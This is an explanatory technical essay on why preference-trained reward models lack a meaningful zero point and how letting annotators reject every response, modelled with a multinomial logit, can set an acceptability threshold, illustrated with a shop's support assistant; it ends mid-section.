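# Letting annotators reject every response: preference data, reward models and acceptability thresholds

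## Why a ranking cannot show that a response is good enough

Preference learning trains AI systems on human judgements about which of several outputs is better. Chatbot developers rely on it because a good answer is hard to specify in advance. Few people could write the ideal reply to an open-ended question, but most can pick the better of two replies. The resulting data rank responses but don't record whether any of them is acceptable, so a developer who uses the data to find the best reply a system has generated still can't tell whether that reply is fit to send.

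Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant how long she has to return an opened pair of headphones. The shop allows 14 days. The language model behind the assistant generates two candidate responses. One is just "60 days". The other gives the same answer after a thank-you for getting in touch and an apology for the trouble. Both are wrong, and either could lead her to miss the refund. An annotator, the person who judges responses for the developer, has to pick one and reasonably picks the politer response.

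### From comparisons to scores

That judgement is one item of preference data: a prompt, the response the annotator chose, and the response that lost. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had evaluators choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a faster variant in which contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner.

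A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word. It is trained on pairs of responses but can then score one response alone, so its score is easily mistaken for a grade. A reward model trained on many comparisons might give the polite headphones reply 2.0 and the curt one 1.0.

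The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors such as sports teams from the results of their matches. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

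If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The gap of 1.0 between the headphones replies gives the higher-scoring one a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 3.0 would give it about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one interpretation of the remaining 27% in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a fixed underlying value, each annotator sees that value through a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. On this interpretation, about a quarter of annotators would choose the curt reply because they dislike padding. The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number captures them, and that different comparisons are independent (*The Hitchhiker's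 Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Real annotators often violate these assumptions, but the problem with the zero point would remain even if they didn't.

### The missing zero

Add the same constant $c$ to both scores. The probability becomes

$$\sigma\big((r(x,y_1)+c) - (r(x,y_2)+c)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

which is what it was before. The headphones replies could score 2.0 and 1.0, or 102 and 101, or −3 and −4, and the model would predict the same 73% each time. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the general version, in which the constant may be a different one for every prompt. Since the predicted probabilities are identical, so is the fit to the data, and a million further comparisons under the same prompt would not favour one set of scores over another. The zero point is missing from the kind of data, and a larger sample of that kind does not supply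 it.

Suppose a second customer is dealing with a shop that does allow 60 days. The two candidate responses are the same as before, but both are now correct, and the annotator again prefers the polite one. Both records contain a winner and a loser, and scores of 2.0 and 1.0 fit them equally well. The reward model therefore gets no training signal that the responses in the first pair would have misled the customer, while those in the second would have helped.

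Richer comparisons still do not show whether a response is good enough. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open chat models, also marked how much better their chosen response was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used these grades to require a wider gap between the scores of clearly different responses. But one response can be significantly better than another even when both are wrong. Sun and colleagues study comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would stop the scores for each prompt from drifting separately. Adding the same constant to every score would still leave these comparisons unchanged, though, and the standard a response has to meet may vary from prompt to prompt.

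Some developers set a zero point for reward by convention. Because shifts in reward did not affect their training loss, the InstructGPT researchers added a bias that gave demonstrations written by their own labellers a mean score of 0. This is sensible before reinforcement learning, the stage that trains the language model to earn high scores, but it does not make zero a pass mark, because a reply can be worse than the average human demonstration and still be usable. A single bias for all prompts also leaves the offset between prompts unchanged.

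Trained reward models' scores are still somewhat informative when compared across prompts, although the Bradley–Terry loss does not require this. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) took 378 prompts with four responses each, all with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and used each of six reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of the whole pool. The selected responses had mean ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from every score the average score of other, separately generated replies to the same prompt. This did not change the ranking within any prompt, but the mean rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest fall for a model trained on pairwise preferences.

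So the offsets were not pure noise, presumably because a network that scores every prompt with the same weights learns something general about which replies people rate well. But a rule that always keeps the top 30% needs no pass mark either, and these results do not locate one. They make it plausible that a raw score carries a little information about quality across prompts, but they do not show that acceptable responses begin at 0, or at 1.7. Using such a score as a safety gate therefore requires an additional calibration step to convert it into a probability, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

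### Winners that fail

Pairs in which both responses fail are common in at least some real datasets. When Meta collected safety comparisons for Llama 2, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the data, only the preferred one was safe in 18%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Annotators were told to focus on adversarial prompts, so 35% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. Each of those unsafe pairs still had a "chosen" response, and the ranking loss trains the reward model to score it above the other unsafe response. Without the separate safety labels, nobody could have told these pairs apart from the rest.

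In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons by clinicians, who also scored responses from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content. The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which was near the bottom of the preference ranking. These figures show that a model can rank high in preference and still have a high failure rate, but they do not establish which model is safer, because the models did not all face the same cases.

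The clinicians' votes rarely contradicted their own scores. In only 4.0% of the comparisons with harmlessness scores did a clinician prefer the response they had scored as more harmful, and for accuracy the figure was 2.1%. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where higher means a better fit), so presentation mattered, as politeness did for the headphones. But even when a clinician correctly picks the less harmful of two harmful answers, the comparison does not record that the chosen answer is harmful too.

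### Best-of-N and the least bad answer

How the scores are used determines whether their missing zero point matters. The problem is clearest in best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. Meta used the same selection step while training Llama 2, sampling several outputs per prompt and fine-tuning on the best.

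If the support assistant generates four replies about the headphones, with scores of 2.6, 2.0, 1.0 and −0.4, the customer receives the one that scored 2.6. If all four wrongly say 60 days, the reply she receives is still wrong. Subtracting 10 from every score would not change which reply is chosen, so a positive score does not show that the reply is good enough.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because it is used to identify the best one. Reinforcement learning is similar. In the standard formulation that Zhao sets out, the ideal trained model raises the probability of high-scoring responses relative to other responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to all their scores has no effect on that model. I think the argument is sound for a system that must always return something, and it helps to explain how the field got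 so far without a fixed zero point for its scores.

A support assistant can pass a customer to a person instead of returning a reply. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a customer-facing chatbot whose least bad reply may comply with company policy but not help the customer, in which case the system should escalate the query to a human agent. A ranking of the replies cannot trigger that escalation, because some reply always ranks first. Generating more replies is not a safe substitute, because on prompts where the language model rarely succeeds, extra candidates also make it more likely that the reward model will overrate a bad one.

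### Letting the annotator say no

Rho and Lee's remedy starts by adding a reject-all option to the annotator's screen, next to the two headphones replies, which lets the annotator decline every candidate response. Economists call this the outside option, after the shopper who looks at everything and buys nothing. An annotator who knows the returns policy rejects both replies.

Rho and Lee include rejections in the training data, so the reward model must assign probabilities to three outcomes: the annotator chooses the curt reply, chooses the polite one, or rejects both. Rejecting both has a fixed score of zero. If someone adds 100 to the scores of both replies, the predicted probability of rejection drops almost to zero, which fits very badly when an annotator has just rejected them. The constant no longer cancels, so it can be estimated from the data. If the developer instead discarded the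 rejections and trained only on the remaining pairs, the constant would cancel as before.

A score above zero then means that a typical annotator would prefer this response to no response. The acceptability threshold is the quality a response needs to score above zero. It can differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative request, where small errors do little harm.

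The reject-all option records what annotators are willing to accept, so the zero can be misplaced when they don't know enough to notice an error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. An annotator who has never seen the 14-day policy will probably accept the polite reply, and the reward model will learn to give it a positive score.

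### Ties, rejections and refusals

Rejecting every response is different from calling a tie, though people easily confuse the two. A tie means that two responses are about equally good, whether both are good or both are poor. Two correct and equally clear replies about the headphones are a tie, and the annotator should accept either. In the original pair, one reply is better than the other, but neither is acceptable. For a manual evaluation in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), two authors used separate labels for "both responses are poor" and "both are good", which a single tie label would have merged.

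Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, has one button for a tie and another for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a "both bad" vote as one in which even the better answer falls below the voter's threshold. If the answers have perceived qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$ and the threshold is $r$, the voter rejects both when $\max(q_a,q_b) < r$, however much $q_a$ and $q_b$ differ. Voters seem to use the buttons this way. When the share of "both bad" votes on unchanged pairs of models rose, the extra votes came from comparisons that would otherwise have had a winner, and the share of ties did not change. Like the headphones replies, the answers in those comparisons were unequal but both inadequate.

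A refusal differs from a reject-all choice because the language model produces it. "I'm sorry, I can't help with returns" is text that the customer would read, so it is a candidate response and an annotator can judge it like any other. The annotation guidelines for *BeaverTails* (2023), a preference dataset for safety training, treat a flat refusal as safe but place it below an answer that adds advice, facts and guidance. In the headphones case, an annotator might well reject the flat refusal together with the two wrong answers, but might accept "I'm not sure about opened items, so I'll check with a colleague", which withholds the answer and is still a decent reply. A developer who codes every refusal as a reject-all choice would lose that distinction and would also train the reward model to score every refusal exactly at the acceptability threshold.

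A team that wants a usable zero therefore has to word the reject-all option, decide who sees it, and choose a model that links rejections to scores. It needs a policy for ties, for near-duplicate candidates, and for acceptability labels that annotators give outside the comparison. It also has to decide which mix of accepted and rejected responses to train on, how to test whether the zero falls where annotators would put it, and when to measure the threshold again, since annotators come and go and their standards may change. For the live system, the team needs a rule for when to send a response, when to generate more, and when to send nothing, and it has to judge whether that rule beats simpler ways of deciding when to stop.

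## Asking annotators whether any response is acceptable

The annotator who judges the headphones replies needs a way to say that neither is acceptable, and how the question is asked limits what the developer can learn from her answer. The developer can add a reject-all button, ask a follow-up question after a forced choice, request a separate label for each response, or show one response at a time.

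### Four ways to ask

Suppose the annotator always prefers the polite reply to the curt one. She might think both are fit to send, only the polite one is, or neither is. She might accept only the polite one if, for example, the shop is strict and doesn't want to send a bare "60 days" even when it is true. The table shows what goes into the dataset in each case.

| How the developer asks | Both acceptable | Only the polite reply acceptable | Neither acceptable |
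|---|---|---|---|
| One question with a reject-all button | Polite wins | Polite wins | Both rejected |
| Forced choice, then "Is your choice acceptable?" | Polite wins; yes | Polite wins; yes | Polite wins; no |
| A label on each response | Yes to both | Yes to polite, no to curt | No to both |
| The polite reply judged alone | Yes | Yes | No |

A reject-all button is the change that adds the least work, because the annotator already reads both responses. Rho and Lee convert the answers into test data by labeling a chosen response acceptable and, if the annotator rejects them all, labeling every response unacceptable. A response that loses to another gets no label, since the annotator might have found it acceptable too. Rejecting nine responses yields nine unacceptable examples but none of the 36 pairwise comparisons that a full ranking would have given. Market researchers have the same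 problem with the "None" option in their surveys. *None Option*, a manual page from the survey software maker Sawtooth Software, warns that a "None" answer reveals very little about a respondent's preferences.

If annotators must pick the better response before saying whether it is acceptable, the developer gets a ranking even when they reject everything. Market researchers call this format dual response. People first pick a product, then answer a second question in which they can decline to buy. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, used a simulation to confirm that the format can make estimates more efficient, and they recommend it where many people may decline. It therefore suits hard prompts, where annotators may reject nearly everything and a single "reject all" button would leave hardly any rankings. However, dual response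 adds a second question to every comparison, and the developer still doesn't learn whether the losing response was acceptable.

The second question can be about the chosen response or about all of them. Diener, Orme and Yardley (Sawtooth Software conference proceedings, 2006) discuss both versions and suggest asking about the chosen product. A perfectly consistent annotator would give the same answer either way, because if her favourite fails, so does everything below it. But an annotator who picked the polite reply for its tone might think only the curt one is safe to send, and a question about her choice would not reveal this.

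People may also apply a standard in the second answer that they didn't apply in the first. Hung, Liu and colleagues found in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* that respondents kept to a budget when they said whether they would buy, but not when they picked a favourite. An annotator might likewise choose a reply for its manner and think about the returns policy only when asked whether to send it. That would make her second answer more useful for a safety gate, but a single reward score would then have to represent two standards.

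Labelling each response as acceptable or unacceptable shows whether the less preferred one was acceptable, but requires one judgement per response. It doesn't rank two responses with the same label, so developers usually collect a preference as well, as Meta did with its safety labels for Llama 2. The two answers can then contradict each other. If an annotator prefers the polite reply but marks only the curt one acceptable, she may have misclicked or used different standards for the two questions. The developer has to ask her again or drop the record. Counting these conflicts also helps the developer check the instructions.

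Judging one response alone is simplest for the annotator. In *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection of prompts and answers, annotators gave existing pairs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down before deciding whether to edit them. The criteria covered the prompt as well as the answer, so a thumbs-down could mean that the prompt was unclear. The criteria also required full sentences, so a correct "14 days" would fail. If different people judge the two headphones replies, their labels may differ only because one person is stricter.

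A response may also look worse when annotators see it alone. Mochon (2013), in *Single Option Aversion*, argues that people shown only one option want to search for more, so they may turn down a product they would otherwise buy. His example is a shopper who would buy a Sony DVD player when another model is on offer, but not when the Sony is the only one.

### How the wording sets the threshold

A reward model learns its acceptability threshold from the cases in which annotators reject every response, so the threshold depends on the instructions for rejecting. Suppose a reply gives the correct 14 days but doesn't mention that the customer needs her receipt. If annotators are told to reject only disastrous replies, perhaps 90% would accept this one. If they are asked "Would you send this?", perhaps 30% would. A model trained on the lenient answers should score the reply above zero, and one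 trained on the strict answers should score it below zero, even if both models rank replies identically.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose instructions are lenient in this sense. Annotators could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or choose "Neither response is valid". They could choose the last option only for "egregious issues", and only if both responses scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. A score of 2 still meant that the response was "usable and helpful in a small way". Annotators had to pick a winner if both responses could be improved but did what the prompt asked without a critical error.

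A response could mislead the user and still win. Annotators were supposed to choose "Neither" when neither response followed the instructions or gave a correct answer, which covers the two headphones replies. But they were supposed to choose "better" when one response was misleading and the other was completely wrong. A reply with the right deadline and an invented free courier service could beat a reply that was wrong throughout. If a developer trained a reward model on these choices, a score of zero would mean something like "not a disaster", which is too low a threshold for a support assistant.

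The guidelines in *Aya Model* (2024), which describes an open multilingual language model, have two tie labels, "Both good" and "Both bad". Annotators were told to use them sparingly, "only if you really can't decide". They were to choose "Both good" if the two responses followed the rules to a similar degree, and "Both bad" if neither could fulfil the task or follow the rules.

Since "Both bad" appears under the advice on ties, a careful annotator could conclude that it applies only when she can't say which of two bad responses is better. She can rank the two headphones replies, so she would pick the polite one, and her rejection of both would not be recorded. "Both good" has a similar problem, because two mediocre responses can follow the rules to a similar degree without being good. Aya's labels are more informative than a single tie button, but a developer can't safely assume that every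 winning response is acceptable.

Chatbot Arena doesn't define "bad" for its "both are bad" button. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, used the same button when they asked visitors to compare chatbots that AI agents had trained. One reason to let visitors set the standard is that most of them know what they wanted from their own question. But one visitor may press the button because of a factual error and another because of a dull joke, and their votes look the same.

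Even a precisely worded question may not put the threshold where customers would. Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio* manual notes that people in surveys exaggerate their willingness to buy, so they choose "None" less often than they would in real shops. Annotators may be lenient for the same reason, since a wrong reply doesn't lose them a refund. The question format also affects the result. The summary of Diener, Orme and Yardley's paper reports a much higher score for "None" with dual response than with a single question. The manual therefore advises researchers to read "None" percentages as relative rather than absolute. A rejection rate can show that one system fails more often than another under the same question. Using zero as a pass mark is an absolute reading, so a developer needs further evidence that customers are satisfied at that point.

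### What developers did with the answers

NVIDIA's researchers let annotators reject both responses, but then discarded any sample that an annotator had rejected. According to Rho and Lee, HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) used the label "Neither response is valid" only to clean the data. Wang and colleagues did the same for its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference. Three to five people annotated each sample, and a single "Neither" was enough to remove it, even if all the other annotators had picked a winner. The reward model therefore trained only on samples with a preferred response. This makes sense if the aim is a clean ranking, but it removes the evidence that would have made zero on the reward scale mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

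HelpSteer3-Preference's published statistics describe the 40,476 samples that remained. They don't include how many were removed because an annotator rejected both responses, so they don't give a rejection rate. Even the share of samples removed would overstate how often individual annotators rejected both responses, because one vote was enough to remove a sample. If each annotator independently chose "Neither" 5% of the time, the rule would remove about 14% of samples with three annotators and 23% of samples with five. Real annotators tend to agree about bad responses, so the share removed would probably be closer to the individual rate.

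Huang and colleagues do report 1,291 accepted votes from the first stage of their study. They had checked, among other things, that voters had time to read both answers. Of these votes, 1,003 had a winner, 159 were ties and 129 were "both are bad", a rejection rate of 10%. This rate comes from one set of newly trained models and one group of visitors, so it is a poor guide to the rate for another system.

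They kept these votes when they rated the models, but counted each one as half a win for each model, like a tie. They took the method from Arena.ai, the leaderboard that grew out of Chatbot Arena. Suppose model A wins 60 votes, model B wins 20, and voters call both answers bad in the other 20. Model A then has 70 wins out of 100. Without the 20 rejections, it would have 60 out of 80, or 75%. On their rating scale, where 400 points stand for tenfold odds, model A's lead would be about 147 points if rejections count as half wins and 191 if they are dropped.

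Half wins pull the two models' ratings closer together, even though the voters may have thought A's bad answer was clearly better than B's. The ratings would be the same if the 20 votes had been ties between excellent answers. This is tolerable for a leaderboard, which only has to rank the models. Later sections cover statistical models that treat ties and rejections differently.

### Declining because the choice is hard

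Shoppers sometimes decline to buy because they like the options but can't choose between them, so a developer may be wrong to read every rejection as "these responses were too poor". Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tested this in seven studies with students. In the first, 190 students imagined shopping for products on sale, and could keep looking or ask for more information instead of buying. When they saw one pair of bookshelf speakers, 62% would buy it. Only about half would buy either pair when there was a second, equally attractive one, but 69% would buy when the second pair was inferior.

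Adding an equally attractive alternative raised the share of people who declined by 11 percentage points on average across four kinds of product. This is the opposite of what Mochon's DVD example suggests, so it isn't safe to assume that showing a response alongside others will make it more, or less, likely to be accepted. The result also conflicts with the choice model that Rho and Lee use, in which an extra option can only make rejection less likely.

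Two good offers may have made the students expect more good offers elsewhere. In a second study, Dhar therefore showed all 300 participants the same five products before they saw the one or two they could buy. Adding an equally attractive alternative still raised the share who declined by 12 points. In a third study, 30 students thought aloud as they chose. Those who declined to choose between two similar products averaged 2.6 favourable thoughts about one and 2.4 about the other, which looks much more like indecision than dislike.

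Two of the later studies suggest how the design of the annotator's screen could affect how often annotators reject both responses. In one, Dhar let 95 students take both of two attractive options, while a separate group of 93 could take only one. The share who took neither was 21 percentage points lower in the group that could take both. A "both are fine" button might similarly reduce how often annotators reject two good replies. In the other study, students who first rated how each feature affected their choice declined to choose 17 percentage points more often than students who didn't. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators also rated each response on five qualities before ranking the pair. Nobody seems to have tested whether such ratings make annotators reject more, but a developer could find out by leaving them off half the screens.

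In the shopping studies, students who first practiced by putting a dollar value on the features chose neither product 15 percentage points less often when the two were close in quality. Practice made no significant difference when one product was clearly better. Annotators may similarly need a few practice pairs in which two good replies differ only slightly.

Brazell and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from two studies using conjoint analysis, in which people choose among products with systematically varied features. They found that choosing "none" depended more on how attractive the products were than on how difficult the decision was. Adding or removing the option also caused little systematic violation of the independence assumption behind the usual choice model. *The 'no-choice' alternative in conjoint choice experiments* (Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel, 2001) also discusses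 conjoint analysis.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Dhar picked products that people generally liked, so they had little reason to decline because of low quality. In a conjoint study the products vary, and some sets are unattractive. If the same holds for annotation, most rejections on hard prompts will be about quality, while the misleading ones will mostly occur when a strong language model writes two good replies. Annotators also have less reason to defer than shoppers do, because they aren't spending money and can't wait for a better reply. Developers can check directly for misleading rejections if annotators also rate each response. Two replies rated 4 out of 5 should not be rejected, and HelpSteer3-Preference's rule that both must score 1 or 2 would flag such a rejection.

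The option to reject every response can affect the data even when nobody uses it. Parker and Schrift (2011) argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that having such an option changes how consumers decide. Annotators who can reject everything may think harder about minimum standards, and so prefer an accurate reply to a charming one. Their rankings might suit a safety gate better than ordinary rankings do, but a developer should be careful about mixing the two in one training set.

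Sometimes an annotator can't tell whether a response is acceptable. The guidelines for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, have annotators "reject the example" if it needs specialist knowledge, if fact-checking takes more than 15 minutes, if the instruction is unclear, or if they don't feel confident. These are good reasons to skip an item, but they aren't evidence that the responses are bad. A developer who merged these rejections with reject-all choices would teach the reward model to mark down responses for being hard to check.

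A separate button for such cases is therefore worthwhile. In *Split-Sample Tests of “No Opinion” Responses in an Attribute-Based Choice Model*, Fenichel, Lupi and colleagues gave some respondents "no opinion" options and others none. They concluded that offering several such options may help to separate people avoiding the effort from people who really are indifferent. In *Including opt-out options in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell and Erdem (2018) complain that researchers, particularly in health, have paid too little attention to the behaviour behind opting out.

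### A sample instruction

The author wrote the instruction below for the shop's support assistant, and nobody has tested it. It combines a forced choice with acceptability labels, which distinguishes all three cases in the table and adds at most two clicks.

1. *"Read the customer's question and both replies. Check what they claim against the returns policy on the right."* The policy has to be on the screen, because few people will go and look for it.

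2. *"If you can't understand the question, or can't check the replies with what you have, press 'Cannot judge' and go to the next item."* This gives uncertain annotators somewhere to go other than the rejection data. The developer should still count these answers, since a large number may mean that the policy is unclear.

3. *"Which reply would you rather the customer received? Choose one even if you would send neither. If they are equally good or equally bad, press 'No difference'."* The developer gets a ranking even when both replies fail. The "No difference" button also means that nobody has to reject two good replies just because she can't separate them.

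4. *"Would you send the reply you chose, exactly as it is? If you don't, a colleague will answer in about ten minutes."* People can only judge whether a reply is better than nothing if they know what "nothing" is. If the customer would have to wait until Monday, annotators might reasonably accept a weaker reply, so the developer should state the real delay. After "No difference", the question is about both replies together.

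5. *"Answer no if the reply is false, if it leaves out something the customer needs in order to act, or if it promises something the shop doesn't offer. Don't answer no because of its tone or a small slip, or because it was hard to choose."* This line does most of the work of setting the threshold. It is stricter than "egregious issues", and the missing receipt is now a reason to reject. A shop that cares a lot about tone should change the line and expect a different zero.

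6. *"If you answered yes, would you also send the other reply?"* The question appears only after a yes, and not after "No difference". A no in line 4 already implies that the reply she liked less fails too, so asking again would waste her time and invite contradictions.

7. *"Treat 'I can't help' or 'I'll ask a colleague' as a reply like any other."* *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators skip an item if either model refuses to respond. That would be a mistake here, because a support assistant has to learn which refusals customers can live with.

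## Fitting a reward whose zero means acceptable

Rho and Lee's model needs only the annotator's choice from each comparison, which is either one of the responses or none of them. The sample instruction can supply this if the developer records "I wouldn't send this" as a rejection of both replies, but doing so discards the ranking of the two. The model must then use one score per reply to predict how often annotators will choose each reply and how often they will reject both.

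### From noisy judgements to probabilities

Rho and Lee assume that an annotator attaches a utility, a number for how much she values an option, to everything she could choose. For response $y_i$ to prompt $x$ it is

$$U_i = \tilde R(x,y_i) + \varepsilon_i .$$

The first term is the response's underlying score, which is the same for every annotator. The second is random noise from whatever makes judgements differ, such as a dislike of padding or a lapse of attention. The reject-all option also has a utility, $U_0 = C(x) + \varepsilon_0$, where $C(x)$ is the acceptability threshold for that prompt. The annotator chooses the option with the highest utility, so she rejects everything when $U_0$ is higher than the utility of every response.

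The noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a draw falls below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. By the formulas in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, the distribution has a mean of 0.577 and a standard deviation of about 1.28. The mean has no effect, because the noise for rejection comes from the same distribution as the noise for the responses.

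To find the probability that option $i$ wins, write $V_i$ for its utility without the noise, so that $V_0 = C(x)$, and suppose that its noise happens to be $t$. Option $i$ beats option $j$ if the noise on $j$ is below $t + V_i - V_j$. The draws are independent, so the chance of beating all the others is a product of such terms. Averaging over the possible values of $t$ gives

$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_{j=0}^{J} e^{V_j-V_i}\Big)\,dt .$$

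The integral looks worse than it is. Call the sum $A$ and substitute $s=e^{-t}$, and what remains is $\int_0^\infty e^{-As}\,ds = 1/A$. Therefore

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{J} e^{V_j}} .$$

Now divide the top and bottom by $e^{C(x)}$. Every score appears with the threshold subtracted from it, which makes it a normalised reward, $R(x,y_i) = \tilde R(x,y_i) - C(x)$. Writing $R_i$ for short,

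$$P(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}} .$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, the weight of rejecting everything. With one response, the formula reduces to $\sigma(R)$, which is ordinary logistic regression on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Without the 1, the formula for two responses is the Bradley–Terry model.

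Economists call this formula the multinomial logit. Rho and Lee take it from Daniel McFadden, who won the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for his work on choices among separate alternatives, such as driving or taking the bus. According to *Logit* (Train, 2009), the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from assumptions about the choice probabilities themselves, and Marley later showed that Gumbel noise leads to it. McFadden proved the converse in 1974, that choice probabilities of this form require Gumbel noise. In ACCESS Magazine, he describes his contribution as finding a practical way to put such ideas into empirical models.

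The formula also covers the "None" option from market research. Lecture slides in NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* give the choice set "Brand 1, Brand 2, Brand 3, None" and note that Brand 1 is called that only because it comes first in the list. Similarly, the left-hand reply on an annotator's screen is defined only by its text, while "None" means the same thing on every screen.

### Two pairs with the same ranking

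In the earlier example, one shop allows 60 days for returns and the other allows 14. Both candidate replies say 60 days. Suppose the polite reply has a normalised reward of 1 at the 60-day shop and the curt one has −1, because that shop is strict about bare answers. At the 14-day shop both replies are wrong, and both scores are two points lower.

| | Shop allows 60 days | Shop allows 14 days |
|---|---|---|
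| Score of the polite reply | 1 | −1 |
| Score of the curt reply | −1 | −3 |
| Annotator chooses the polite reply | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Annotator chooses the curt reply | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Annotator rejects both | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Bradley–Terry preference for the polite reply | 0.88 | 0.88 |

For the first column, the weights are $e^1 = 2.718$, $e^{-1} = 0.368$ and 1, which add up to 4.086. Each probability is a weight divided by that total. (The second column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) About a quarter of the annotators at the second shop would still send the polite reply, presumably because they didn't check the policy.

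The Bradley–Terry row is the same because both scores fell by the same amount. Suppose each shop collects 1,000 judgements that match the predictions. The first gets 665 votes for the polite reply, 90 for the curt one and 245 rejections. The second gets about 260, 35 and 705. If both shops discard the rejections, as NVIDIA's researchers did, the first keeps 755 pairs and the second 295, and the polite reply wins 88% of the time in each. The second dataset is smaller, but the remaining votes contain no evidence that its replies were worse.

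### What fixes the zero

Divide the probability of choosing a response by the probability of rejecting everything, and the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms gives

$$R(x,y_i) = \log \frac{P(\text{choose } y_i)}{P(\text{reject all})} .$$

A response's normalised reward is the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting the whole set. The first shop can calculate its two rewards from its counts, as $\log(665/245)$ = 1.0 and $\log(90/245)$ = −1.0. Adding 1 to both scores would cut the predicted rejection rate from 24% to 11%, and no other pair of scores reproduces all three counts. Statisticians say the data identify the reward, meaning that with enough observations only one answer fits.

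Users of the Bradley–Terry model usually fix a zero too, if only because the fitting procedure needs one to settle on a single set of scores. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all the items to add up to zero. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes zero useless as a pass mark, because at least one item must score above zero unless all the scores are equal, however bad the items are. Under this rule, the two wrong headphones replies would score 1 and −1, the same as the two correct ones.

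Identification does not fix the scale of the scores. Rho and Lee set the scale of the noise to 1, and a different choice would give different scores. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) gives a version of the formula in which every utility is multiplied by a parameter inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. So the scores measure distance from the threshold in units of annotator noise, and only a score of zero stays the same when the noise changes. If the first shop hired annotators whose judgements were twice as noisy, with the same standards on average, its fitted scores would shrink from 1 and −1 to 0.5 and −0.5. The signs would not change, but the polite reply would no longer clear a bar set at 0.8.

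Rho and Lee don't estimate the threshold, $C(x)$, separately. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the underlying score and the threshold, so a reply with a reward of −1 could be a decent answer to a question on which people are strict or a poor answer to one on which they are lenient. The network is trained to output this difference, $R$, directly, which is enough to decide whether a reply is acceptable and avoids fitting a second model. However, a developer can't check whether the learned threshold is stricter for, say, medical questions than for requests for poems.

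A real dataset rarely contains 1,000 judgements of the same pair. It may well contain only one, which isn't enough to determine two log-odds. The reward model therefore has to generalize from one prompt to similar ones, and a particular network may not come close to the right answer, even though that answer is unique.

### What each answer does to the scores

Training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that make the annotators' answers most probable. For one comparison in which the annotator took option $d$, with $d=0$ for a rejection, the log-likelihood is

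$$\ell = R_d - \log\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}\Big), \qquad R_0 = 0 .$$

The full objective adds this up over all comparisons. They can contain different numbers of responses, so a developer could mix pairs with sets of four, or with single responses. Differentiating with respect to one score gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial R_i} = \mathbf{1}[d=i] - P(\text{choose } y_i),$$

where the first term is 1 if the annotator chose $y_i$ and 0 if she didn't. The gradient is what happened minus what the model expected. To get the gradient for the weights, multiply each of these numbers by $\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y_i)$, the direction in weight space that raises that response's score, and add the results.

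If the model currently gives the two replies scores of 1 and −1, the possible answers have these effects:

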